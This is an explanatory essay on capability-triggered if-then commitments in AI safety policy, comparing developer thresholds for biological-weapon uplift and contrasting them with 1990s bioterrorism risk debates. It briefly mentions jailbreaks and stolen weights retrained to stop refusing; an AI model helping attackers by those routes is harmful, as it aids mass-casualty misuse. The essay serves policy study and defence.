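# Capability-triggered if-then commitments in reasoning about AI and biological weapons

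## What a capability-triggered commitment is

In AI safety, an if-then commitment is a rule that if an AI model has a particular dangerous capability, its developer will hold it back until specified safeguards are in place. The standard example comes from Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Suppose a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep a copy. A model without the capability must be tested to show that it lacks it, but faces no new restrictions.

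The example consists of a threat model, a capability threshold, an evaluation with a safety buffer, required safeguards, and a duty to delay if the safeguards are not ready.

### The threat model

A threat model is a specific account of how harm would come about: who acts, what they lack, and what the AI system would supply. In Karnofsky's example, they lack expertise. He argues that someone with the right training could make certain chemical or biological weapons on a fairly modest budget, though he notes that experts dispute this for biological weapons. Few people have the training, and fewer still would want to use it to make weapons. Karnofsky cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people have one relevant skill, and adds that others might think the number is lower. An AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser, answering questions and diagnosing problems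 from photographs, would make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model.

This hypothesis could be wrong. When Karnofsky wrote, researchers were still testing whether a remote expert could talk a novice through the work. Even with excellent advice, tight enough controls on materials such as synthetic DNA might keep a weapon out of reach.

### The capability threshold

The threshold is the level of ability that activates the commitment. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire and sets it at the point where a malicious actor, advised by the model, would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His footnotes describe an actor with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and give more than 10 percent as an example of a "substantial" chance. He leaves "catastrophically damaging" open, but offers the Covid-19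 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

The threshold therefore includes the probability that an attempt succeeds. This is easy to confuse with the probability that anyone makes an attempt, which the definition does not include.

Companies usually express the threshold in terms of uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of success, or the quality of their work, compared with using only other available sources. If, hypothetically, 2 in 100 determined novices would succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 12 in 100 would succeed if they also had the model, the uplift would be ten percentage points. A model that only repeats information found in any library provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

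Much depends on the baseline against which a model's help is measured. For its biological threshold, OpenAI counts help beyond what the tools available in 2021 provide, according to the text quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. If the baseline were instead whatever is on the market today, each developer could point to its rivals' models and argue that its own added nothing.

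### Evaluation and the safety buffer

Someone then has to find out whether a given model has reached the capability threshold. A conclusive experiment would be to recruit determined people without expertise, give some of them the model, ask everyone to make and release a weapon, and compare the results. Nobody could responsibly run that experiment, so researchers have to use substitutes.

The closest substitute that Karnofsky describes is a laboratory study in which novices attempt harmless tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the real work. These studies are informative but slow and expensive. Another option is to have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat. This provides no information about existing models, but it shows where advice helps most and might show that the threat model was mistaken. The cheapest option, and the most common when he wrote, is a set of chemistry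 and biology questions. These are strictly easier than the task of concern, so a model that does badly on them would probably be a poor adviser, but a high score doesn't establish that a model would be a good one.

An evaluation can underestimate a model's capability if the prompting is clumsy or the model lacks tools, which is why evaluators try hard to draw out its best performance. It can also overestimate capability if the model has memorised the answers.

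Training also moves in jumps, so a developer that waited for clear proof of the capability would often find it too late. The remedy is a buffer, which makes the safeguards due when tests suggest that the threshold is near. Under Anthropic's first policy, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes, the company would test its models each time "effective compute" had grown fourfold. (Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both makes a ninefold increase.) The company aimed to have its tests trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute that would raise real concern. A model that narrowly missed the trigger at one check could grow at most fourfold before the next, so it would still be below the level of concern when the next test triggered.

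The arithmetic works only if someone knows how a model sixfold short of the threshold would score on a biology test. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise one. Since then, it has set the buffer more by judgement than by measurement.

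### The required safeguards

A would-be attacker can get dangerous advice from an AI model by using the developer's product or by stealing the model itself, so some safeguards are meant to prevent misuse of the product and others to prevent theft of the model.

To prevent misuse by users, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and sometimes try to remove the dangerous knowledge altogether. The main worry is the jailbreak, a way of talking to a model that gets it to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. To test these safeguards, a developer can employ a red team, people who try to get the forbidden help, and accept the safeguards only if the team fails.

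The other set of safeguards protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model outside the developer's controls and train it to stop refusing requests, so careful screening of users achieves little once the weights have leaked. RAND, an American research institute, has published guidelines on the security needed against different kinds of thieves, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw on them.

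For this threat, publishing a model's weights, as developers of "open" models do, has the same effect as a leak, so there is an obvious case for a commitment that bars open release above the threshold. Karnofsky treats the matter as unsettled, though, because open models bring large benefits, and some risks might justify tighter security but not the loss of those benefits.

How strong the safeguards need to be depends on the threat model. Anthropic attached its "ASL-3" security standard to help with known weapons, and in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that standard had to withstand. Its reasoning, given in the changelog of its current policy, is that the feared scenario involves large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, that a jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft, and that only a few employees could steal the weights anyway.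 This is plausible, but Anthropic wrote both the threat model and the exemption based on it.

### The duty to delay

The last part, which makes the others binding, is that the developer waits if the safeguards are not ready when the model is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original 2023 promise as one "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deployment at its High threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. At its Critical threshold, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

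In August 2026, for example, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It therefore paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

A company that expects its models to reach a threshold in two years, and knows it will have to stop if its defences are not ready, also has a reason to start building them now. Anthropic reported that several of its teams, including security and red-teaming, had to hire faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time.

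Exceptions to these commitments existed almost from the start. METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, suggested wording that would let a developer continue if others were pressing ahead with comparably dangerous models and the developer had exhausted every other way of reducing the risk. Since February 2026, Anthropic's own commitment to delay has depended on its competitors' position.

### Origins, 2023 to 2024

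In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR to define, and argue publicly for, what they called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first on September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on December 18, and Google DeepMind followed on May 17, 2024, the earliest date in the version list on its *Frontier Safety* page.

In these first texts, Anthropic and OpenAI used the full if-then structure, tying particular safeguards to particular levels of capability. Google DeepMind named its capability levels and listed possible safeguards, but left the choice of safeguards for each level to be decided case by case.

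At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce similar frameworks before a follow-up summit in France in early 2025. They included Meta, Mistral and xAI, all known for open models. The sixteen companies agreed to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that point. The Seoul commitments therefore set limits on risk, whereas the companies' own frameworks mostly set limits on capability. The difference matters because risk, unlike capability, depends partly on who might attack.

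Karnofsky's paper appeared that September, and its acknowledgements credit the term "if-then commitments" to another paper. He described the work as experimenting and prototyping. He expected voluntary promises to give way under commercial pressure unless regulation eventually backed them, and he thought the approach was a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. The approach still spread. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies and lists capability thresholds first among the components they share.

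### The frameworks now in force

The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is 3.4, effective July 8, 2026. It is the fourth revision since a comprehensive rewrite that February. In October, the company was still updating the roadmap of safety goals that came with the rewrite (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026).

Google DeepMind follows version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026. The main change is an earlier tier of "Tracked Capability Levels", which trigger assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level", the company's name for its main thresholds. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the revision also raised the security standard for misuse risks.

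OpenAI's position is less settled. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, reduced the earlier four levels to two, High and Critical (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document because the text no longer fits the systems it is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later it was still using version 2, under which it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced work on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk of a system. OpenAI does not appear to have released a finished replacement for version 2, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind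 seems to have issued a new version of its own framework since August.

OpenAI still supports the if-then form. In December 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They favour basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. That trigger would respond largely to general ability, unlike Karnofsky's narrow tripwire for weapons advice.

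### Capability without likelihood

A conventional estimate of the risk from an AI-assisted attack would multiply three quantities: the chance that someone makes an attempt, the chance that the attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. Karnofsky's threshold sets a level for the chance of success and covers only weapons that could do enormous harm, but it leaves out the chance of an attempt. Developers can still consider likelihood after the commitment has been triggered. OpenAI, for example, evaluates how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place.

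A capability trigger depends only on what a model can do, but whether an attack happens depends on people. Ignoring how many people would try one could lead to error in either direction. If hardly anyone ever would, expensive safeguards do very little to reduce risk. But if many people would, a model just short of the threshold may already be too dangerous to release. This leaves open whether such a trigger is a sound way to reason about risk.

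## What the trigger measures and what it leaves out

### Attempts, success and damage

For a single year, the conventional estimate of risk is

expected harm = N × p × D

N is the number of attempts that year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage when one does. Suppose a new AI model raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁ and changes nothing else. The harm it adds each year is then

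added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

The difference in brackets is the uplift. A capability threshold depends on the uplift and on a minimum for D, but not on N.

So the trigger still includes a probability, and Karnofsky's 10 percent means little without his description of the actor. If the same person had five years instead of six months, or had a trained colleague, a model that falls well short of the threshold under his description might meet it.

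The 10 percent is also a level (p₁), whereas uplift is a change. The ideal experiment in Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment tests for both, since people with the model should succeed reasonably often and more often than a control group without it. The distinction matters if unaided attempts already succeed fairly often. If 9 in 100 novices would succeed with textbooks alone, a model that raised that to 11 would pass the 10 percent mark while adding very little. If hardly any would succeed unaided, the level and the uplift are nearly equal.

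Developers set different minimums for damage. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. With a single threshold, damage above the minimum makes no difference, so a weapon that would kill ten thousand people counts the same as one that would kill ten million. This is one reason to have a separate threshold for novel weapons, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

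The expected number of attempts does matter earlier, when someone decides where to set the threshold. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion. Because these are likelihoods of the catastrophe itself, they already include a guess about how many people would try. He adds that, in principle, safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, counting the benefits they delay. That calculation also requires an estimate of how many attempts to expect. His estimates were rough, and he concedes that none of the threat modelling behind them had yet produced an in-depth public report.

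OpenAI's published criteria for tracking a capability require a plausible causal path to severe harm, and the harm must be new, measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy. They don't require even a rough estimate of how often anyone would attempt to cause such harm, and they set no minimum.

### How developers word the biological thresholds

Some of the thresholds describe an ability, meaning what someone could do with the model. Others look similar but describe a risk, which also depends on N, whether or not the developer meant to include it.

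Anthropic's current policy has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). Google DeepMind's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must do | Damage | Compared with | Stated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 text, as Karnofsky quotes it | Anyone with access, non-state attackers first | "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate harm | Catastrophic | Search engines, textbooks and the like | Risk |
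| Anthropic, CB-1, version 3.4 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | "serious potential" for catastrophe | Not specified | Ability |
| Anthropic, CB-2, February 2026 | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Potentially far beyond Covid-19 | Not specified | Ability |
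| Anthropic, CB-2, since May 2026 | A well-resourced team | "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, from design to deployment | Potentially comparable to Covid-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 | Ability |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat | Severe harm, as defined above | Tools available in 2021 | Ability |
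| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no one | Enable the expert to develop a novel threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle unaided | For novel threats, comparable to the most dangerous class of agents | Not specified | Ability |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Give uplift that results in "additional expected harm" | Severe | A world without generative AI | Risk |

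Anthropic and Google DeepMind have changed their thresholds in opposite directions. Taken literally, Anthropic's 2023 text required a judgment about how many attackers there were, since a model can't raise the risk of attack if nobody would attack. Its current text describes what people could do with the model. In the 2024 Google DeepMind wording that Karnofsky reproduces, a model reached the critical level if it was capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats. Google DeepMind's current threshold depends on expected harm, and its lower "tracked" level depends on a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm.

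Google DeepMind's estimates of expected harm may be narrower than the full product of N, p and D that the term suggests. In a 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google describes estimating how much harm could follow if a relevant actor received uplift in a given scenario, which seems to assume that there is an attacker. The company calls these estimates highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are lacking, and uses them partly to decide which scenarios to prioritize.

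OpenAI lists abilities and their associated risks in adjacent columns. The risk beside the High threshold is a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of chemical or biological terror attacks. This is the clearest arrangement of the three, because a reader can see which statement evaluators have to test and which one explains why the result matters to OpenAI. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* with separate risk tiers to show how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

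Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026, explaining briefly that the change would "better track the threat model of concern". The revision lowered the minimum damage from far beyond that of Covid-19 to a comparable level, but it raised the amount of help a model must provide. In February, a model had only to help a team significantly. Now it has to replace, for the whole job, a kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world, according to a footnote. A model that saved an expert team a year of work without replacing the missing specialist would arguably have met the February threshold, at least for a sufficiently destructive weapon, but would not meet the May one.

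The new text also includes the empirical claim that scarce human expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to novel weapons. If the main barrier turned out to be equipment or money, it isn't obvious what would count as reaching the threshold.

The words "significantly" and "meaningfully" leave the most room for argument, and neither CB-1 nor OpenAI's High threshold defines them with a number. It is also unclear whether an evaluator should measure the increase in percentage points or as a multiple. A model that raises novices' chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 makes them ten times as likely to succeed but adds less than one percentage point, and the two measures point to different decisions. The words also leave open which novice matters. Help that is useless to the average person may be enough for the most talented one in a thousand, and a popular product will reach many unusual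 people. OpenAI's threshold specifies a "counterfactual" comparison with a 2021 baseline, but not how large the difference must be.

In 2024 Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, pointed out that the thresholds developers then used were vaguely worded. He thought the vagueness did little harm while models were weak, because a model that failed easy biology questions was below the threshold on nearly any reading. Once models pass the easy tests, how the threshold is read matters a great deal. He proposed pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the capability, but no practical test would be left to show it, so he argues that developers should assume a strong possibility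 that the model has it.

### A duty, a counterfactual and a prediction

A sentence that begins "if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon" can end in several ways, and people often slide from one ending to another:

- **Duty:** the developer must have safeguards in place.
- **Counterfactual:** if such a novice tried, they would succeed much more often with the model than without it.
- **Prediction:** if the developer releases the model without safeguards, there will be more attacks.

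To say that a model has the capability is more or less to say that it would help someone who tried to make a biological weapon. Uplift studies test whether it would, and the answer can be yes even if nobody ever tries.

For the prediction to come true, the counterfactual usually has to be true, and people also have to attempt an attack. Karnofsky includes this second condition when he writes that an AI adviser could expand the number of people able to produce and deploy such weapons "if they so choose". How many would choose to is a separate question. Difficulty probably deters some would-be attackers, so a model that raises the chance of success could also raise the number of attempts. Suppose unaided novices succeed 2 percent of the time and novices with the model succeed 12 percent of the time. With one attempt per decade, expected successes rise from 0.02 to 0.12 per decade. If four more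 people try because the odds are better, the figure rises to 0.6. An uplift study would miss the increase from 0.12 to 0.6. The prediction could also come true without any uplift, if a model's reputation persuaded more people to try with the same poor odds.

A duty is something a company keeps or breaks, not a claim that is true or false, so a company can keep it without believing that attacks are coming. But justifying the burden on the company takes both the counterfactual and the prediction. Safeguards would withhold nothing useful to an attacker if the model gave no real help, and they would prevent no attacks if nobody would ever try. The prediction doesn't have to be certain or precise, but the chance of more attacks must be above zero, and a modest chance may be enough where the damage could be enormous.

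News coverage tends to blur the difference between classifying a model's capability and predicting attacks. In June 2025, OpenAI executives told Axios that they expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold soon. They were forecasting a classification, which depends on what a novice could do with the model's help. Fortune (2025) reported that the next models "could significantly increase the risk of biological weapon development", which is closer to a prediction about attacks. The inference is understandable, since OpenAI's own table lists more frequent attacks as the risk associated with High. But that risk applies to a model without safeguards, and the High classification requires OpenAI to add safeguards before release. If they work, a model can reach High and be released without making an attack much more likely. Fortune did mention that the company was increasing its safety testing.

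The opposite mistake is to infer from a lack of attacks that the model never had the capability. In the example with one attempt per decade and a 12 percent chance of success, there is an 88 percent chance of no successful attack in ten years, even if the model has no safeguards.

### The same model in two worlds

If, as before, the model raises an attempt's chance of success from 2 to 12 percent, and each successful attack does $100 billion of damage, the expected cost of releasing the model without safeguards depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt per decade, the release adds 0.1 successful attacks per decade, at an expected cost of $1 billion a year. With a hundred attempts per decade, it adds ten, at an expected cost of $100 billion a year. Evaluators would get identical results in both cases, and the model would be over Karnofsky's 10 percent line in both.

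If effective safeguards cost society $5 billion a year in delays and lost uses, they would be well worth the cost in the busy world but not in the quiet one. People who disagree about N can therefore agree that the model has reached the threshold and still reasonably disagree about whether the safeguards are worth having.

The opposite error can occur with a weaker model. Suppose it raises the chance of success only from 2 to 5 percent. It therefore falls below the 10 percent line and faces no restrictions, but in the busy world it adds three successful attacks per decade, thirty times as many as the stronger model adds in the quiet world.

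The capability measure is still useful. Whatever the value of N, it is roughly the same for all models that reach the same users, so the model with the larger uplift is the more dangerous one. We can therefore use capability to rank models by danger without knowing N, but the ranking alone doesn't tell us where to set the threshold.

The busy world can't be ours, because a hundred attempts per decade with a 2 percent chance of success would have caused about two catastrophes per decade before anyone built an AI model. Either the number of attempts (N) is lower or the unaided chance of success (p₀) is much lower. The historical record can't easily distinguish these, because it reflects only the product of N and p₀. A long run without catastrophe is consistent with either very few attempts or many hopeless ones. A model that made hopeless attempts workable would be far more dangerous if there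 were many of them.

When Google DeepMind judges whether its safeguards are good enough after the trigger is met, it may consider how often people attempt misuse. The safeguards must be stronger if the data suggest that attempts are likely, and may be weaker if they suggest otherwise. A world with few attempts and a world with many would then get the same finding about capability but different levels of protection, which seems right. The weakness is that past attempts took place when success was harder, so a low historical count may underestimate how many people would try once a capable model was available.

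### When another step still blocks the attacker

Suppose an attack requires expert knowledge and a controlled material, and the chances of obtaining each are independent. An AI model raises a novice's chance of getting the knowledge right from 10 to 80 percent. Suppliers check their customers, so the chance of getting the material is 1 percent with or without the model. The novice's chance of getting both rises from 0.1 to 0.8 percent.

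This model gives an uplift of 70 percentage points on a test of knowledge alone, but less than one percentage point for the whole attack. Karnofsky allowed for such a case.

Whether the model reaches a threshold depends on the threshold's wording. It doesn't reach Karnofsky's, which requires a substantial chance of both producing and releasing the weapon. It probably doesn't reach Google DeepMind's either, since an eightfold increase from almost nothing still leaves very little expected harm. OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether novices could create the threat, and here they mostly couldn't. If the obstacle lay in releasing the weapon instead, the model could reach High even though hardly anyone could complete an attack. CB-1 is less clear. It covers both making and deploying a weapon, but a reader could reasonably say that a model "significantly helps" if it removes one of the two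 main obstacles.

The same arithmetic applies to evaluations that divide the work into stages. OpenAI describes tests across five stages, from the initial idea to release. Suppose a novice with the model's help had a 90 percent chance of getting through each of four stages and a 1 percent chance at the fifth. The chance of completing all five would be about 0.7 percent, even though the average across the stages, 72 percent, looks alarming. As long as the chance of getting through one stage stays very low, the overall chance does too, even if the other four are high.

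If the suppliers stopped checking and the chance of getting the material rose to 50 percent, a novice with the model would succeed 40 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent without it. That would put the model far over Karnofsky's line, even though the model itself had not changed. Whether a model meets the trigger therefore depends partly on outside conditions, such as controls on materials. A developer that tests each model only once, before release, could miss a model that crosses the line later.

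Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models, which gives it a regular chance to notice such a change. A company can then tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't take back weights it has published. That is a good reason to judge an open release as if today's obstacles might disappear.

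## How the commitment compares with arguing from what is possible

In the 1990s, American officials and scientists warned that terrorists could carry out a catastrophic biological attack. Much of the discussion did not consider how likely such an attack was, and by 1999 critics were calling that a poor basis for spending public money. A capability trigger also leaves out the chance that anyone attempts an attack, so the same criticism might apply to it.

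### Possibility-based reasoning

In its simplest form, the argument behind such a warning goes like this:

1. A catastrophic attack is possible.
2. Nobody can rule it out.
3. The harm would be immense.
4. Therefore, we should act now.

The first premise is a claim about the world, such as that the necessary materials and expertise exist, and the second is a claim about what people know. An attack can be technically possible even if there is excellent evidence that nobody is planning one.

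The conclusion follows from these premises only if we also assume that a large enough harm justifies precautions whenever it is possible, however improbable. An argument that relies on this assumption is possibility-based. One way to check for it is to vary the probability and see whether the advice changes. Suppose an attack would do $1 trillion of damage. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 each year, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, and if the chance is 1 in 10 million, it is $100,000 a year. Someone who recommends the same precautions in both cases is reasoning from possibility.

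In *Worst Cases*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2005) defends "possibilistic" thinking, which emphasizes consequences over probabilities. In the University of Chicago Press' *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he makes the fairly moderate claim that it should balance probabilistic thinking, which he believes people have come to treat as the only rational kind. Airline passengers know that crashes are extremely rare and what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet, and Clarke thinks it is reasonable to worry about both the probability and the consequences. He also points out that people buy life insurance even though they will probably not die today, and that we call those who don't buy it irresponsible.

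These examples show that a low probability is not enough reason to ignore a disaster, but not that we can do without probabilities. The passengers still board the plane, presumably because they know crashes are rare. Life insurance is affordable because few policyholders die in any one year, and an insurer that ignored the chance of death could not set a price.

Clarke also asks who would now say that we should have ignored Chernobyl or the attacks of September 11. Probably nobody would, but we ask that question only about disasters that happened. A planner in 1985 would have had to choose among a great many imaginable disasters, most of which never occurred. Clarke devotes a chapter to the "perils of probabilism", but a planner who gave up on probabilities altogether would have no obvious way to choose.

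One of Clarke's best examples is the flooding of New Orleans in 2005, but he calls that disaster predictable and says engineers knew how to prevent it, so it was more than a bare possibility. A reviewer for Christianity Today complained that Clarke's use of "worst cases" was fuzzy. This example shows why that matters, since good evidence of danger is a much better reason to act than a lack of proof that we are safe.

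### Warnings from the 1990s

In March 1995 a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed a dozen people. Americans quickly became more concerned about chemical and biological terrorism afterwards, and much of the argument was about what attackers might be able to do and how poorly prepared cities were.

Siegrist (1999), in *The Threat of Biological Attack*, described weaknesses in American medical services. Common emergencies could already overwhelm emergency rooms in major cities, and much of the emergency medical capability was in downtown areas that an attacker might target. A national system had voluntary access to about 100,000 hospital beds, but not all of them had the specialized equipment that patients might need. These facts are good evidence that an attack would be hard to cope with, but they are not evidence about whether anyone would carry one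 out.

In *Bioterrorism as a Public Health Threat*, D. A. Henderson worried about expertise, citing Vector, a former Soviet bioweapons facility that had employed 4,000 people. In the autumn of 1997, visitors found it half empty, with a handful of guards who had not been paid for months. No one could say where the scientists had gone. This argument is stronger than pointing to an unprepared hospital, because it identifies people who had relevant skills. But nobody knew whether they were working for a terrorist group or in ordinary jobs such as driving taxis, and the worry depends on that uncertainty.

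The clearest example is Jonathan Tucker's *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, an article written after the Tokyo attack. According to Pilat, in *Chemical and Biological Terrorism after Tokyo*, Tucker considered another large attack unlikely, but thought the potential deaths and psychological trauma were enough to justify a significant national investment in planning, medical training and stockpiles of medicine. Jessica Stern, in her reply to Tucker, *Weapons of Mass Impact*, also thought that terrorists remained unlikely to use biological weapons to kill people by the hundreds of thousands. Tucker did consider probability, and believed that the Tokyo attack had "lowered the threshold for future disasters". But "unlikely" could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, and the right size for a national investment depends heavily on the difference.

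Some warnings did include a likelihood. In January 1999, as Schmid recounts in *Terrorism and the Use of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, President Bill Clinton said intelligence reports had persuaded him that a terrorist group was "highly likely" to launch or threaten a germ or chemical attack on American soil within five years. The prediction was weaker than it sounded, because a threat alone would fulfil it, even if no one had made a weapon.

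### The criticism in 1999

That September, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, questioned the basis for the spending. In *Combating Terrorism* (1999), GAO reported that the health department had spent $7 million on bioterrorism work in fiscal year 1996 and about $160 million in 1999, and wanted $230 million for 2000. Yet nobody had carried out a national assessment of the risk of chemical and biological terrorism.

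GAO recommended that a team of experts from several disciplines use intelligence about terrorists to develop realistic scenarios and rank them by the likelihood of a successful attack. The government could then use the ranking to decide how to spend its money, instead of relying solely on worst cases. GAO argued that some possible attacks are more likely than others, and that without knowing which, it could not tell whether the planned stockpile of medicines contained the right items in the right quantities. It did not conclude that the threat was small.

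By then Tucker had also become a critic. In 1999 he and Amy Sands published "An Unlikely Threat", and in his introduction to *Toxic Terror* (2000) he complained that much of the discussion had concentrated on the vulnerability of large cities and neglected the threat itself. A modern city's vulnerability is potentially unlimited, so a government can't decide how much to spend by studying it. Tucker thought a real threat requires a group with both the capability and the motivation to use such weapons, and he believed that only a small subset of terrorist groups was likely to have the technical knowledge. *The Bioterrorism Threat*, an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, similarly says that the perceived threat was far worse than anything yet experienced and was largely driven by technology.

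The critics' own remedy was hard to apply. At a House Committee on Government Reform hearing on GAO's findings (*Combating Terrorism*, 2000), the chairman, Christopher Shays, agreed that looking only at vulnerability would draw resources "in 1,000 directions". But he also worried that a rigid ranking of terrorists by their histories, capabilities and intentions would understate attacks that were improbable but enormously harmful. He asked GAO's witness, Henry Hinton, whether a nuclear, biological or chemical attack would take place in the United States within 20 years. Hinton answered that, according to the intelligence community, the likelihood of an attempt was growing. He did not say how likely an attempt was, and ranking scenarios requires at least a rough estimate of that.

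### The two arguments, premise by premise

Both arguments depend on claims about what could happen. The 1990s warnings pointed to attackers who could already find the expertise, and Karnofsky's threat model describes an AI adviser that could supply it. But someone who makes the older argument has to assert that a catastrophic attack is possible, or there is no reason to act. A company that makes an if-then commitment can state the claim about its models as a condition, so it can make the commitment even if it believes that none of them will ever reach the threshold.

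In the 1990s, the claim that nobody could rule out a biological attack was about the whole attack, including the plans of people whom no one had identified. It is hard to imagine what could have disproved it. Finding every scientist who had left Vector would have removed only one source of worry. An if-then commitment replaces this claim with the condition that a particular model would substantially help a particular kind of person. The developer can investigate that by testing the model.

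**The harm would be immense.** There is little difference here. Both arguments get much of their force from the size of the catastrophe.

Someone arguing from what is possible concludes that we should act now, whereas the commitment puts off the costly action until its condition is met. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its next model will reach the threshold. Adding safeguards regardless would cost $100 million. Running an accurate test first would cost $5 million plus 30 percent of $100 million, or $35 million on average. The saving is smaller in practice, because safeguards take time to build and a sensible developer starts early. But a developer whose model tests below the threshold also doesn't have to restrict it.

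Waiting for evidence is reasonable only if the evidence arrives before the harm. A developer can test a model before releasing it, which makes AI models unusually well suited to an if-then rule, unlike terrorism in general. If the government in 1999 had promised to stockpile medicines once a terrorist group became able to make a catastrophic weapon, it might not have learned that the condition was met until people fell ill. GAO noted that a biological release could go unnoticed for several days. Officials who wanted to prepare in advance had a valid concern that an if-then rule would not have addressed. The same problem arises if the first capable model belongs to a developer that has made no commitment and runs no tests.

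Neither the commitment nor the argument from what is possible includes the probability of an attempt. A trigger based on a model's ability gives the same result whether attempts are common or rare. So the commitment requires evidence about the model, but it still relies on what is possible when it comes to attackers. Tucker's complaint that others had neglected motivation therefore also applies to the commitment.

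### Manson's three conditions

Philosophers discuss arguments like these as versions of the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry about threats to health or the environment. In 2002 Neil Manson argued that every version has the same three-part structure, as Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*:

- The **damage condition** specifies the harm.
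- The **knowledge condition** specifies what we must know about the causal connection between an activity and that harm.
- The **remedy** is what we should do when both conditions hold.

Manson uses the term "catastrophe principle" for the version in which the harm is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is mere possibility. The simplest form of the 1990s argument applies this principle to terrorism.

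His objection to it resembles a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended Christian belief as a precaution against eternal punishment, and the reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who adopt beliefs to protect themselves. Similarly, a precaution might always lead to catastrophe itself, so if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify acting, the principle requires us both to take the precaution and to avoid it.

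In the bioterrorism debate, Tucker reported that the FBI recorded more than 150 anthrax hoaxes in 1998, compared with one in 1997. He thought sensational coverage might have made these weapons more attractive to potential perpetrators. Public warnings could therefore have prevented a catastrophe or helped to cause one. To choose between warning people and keeping quiet, we'd need some idea of which was more likely.

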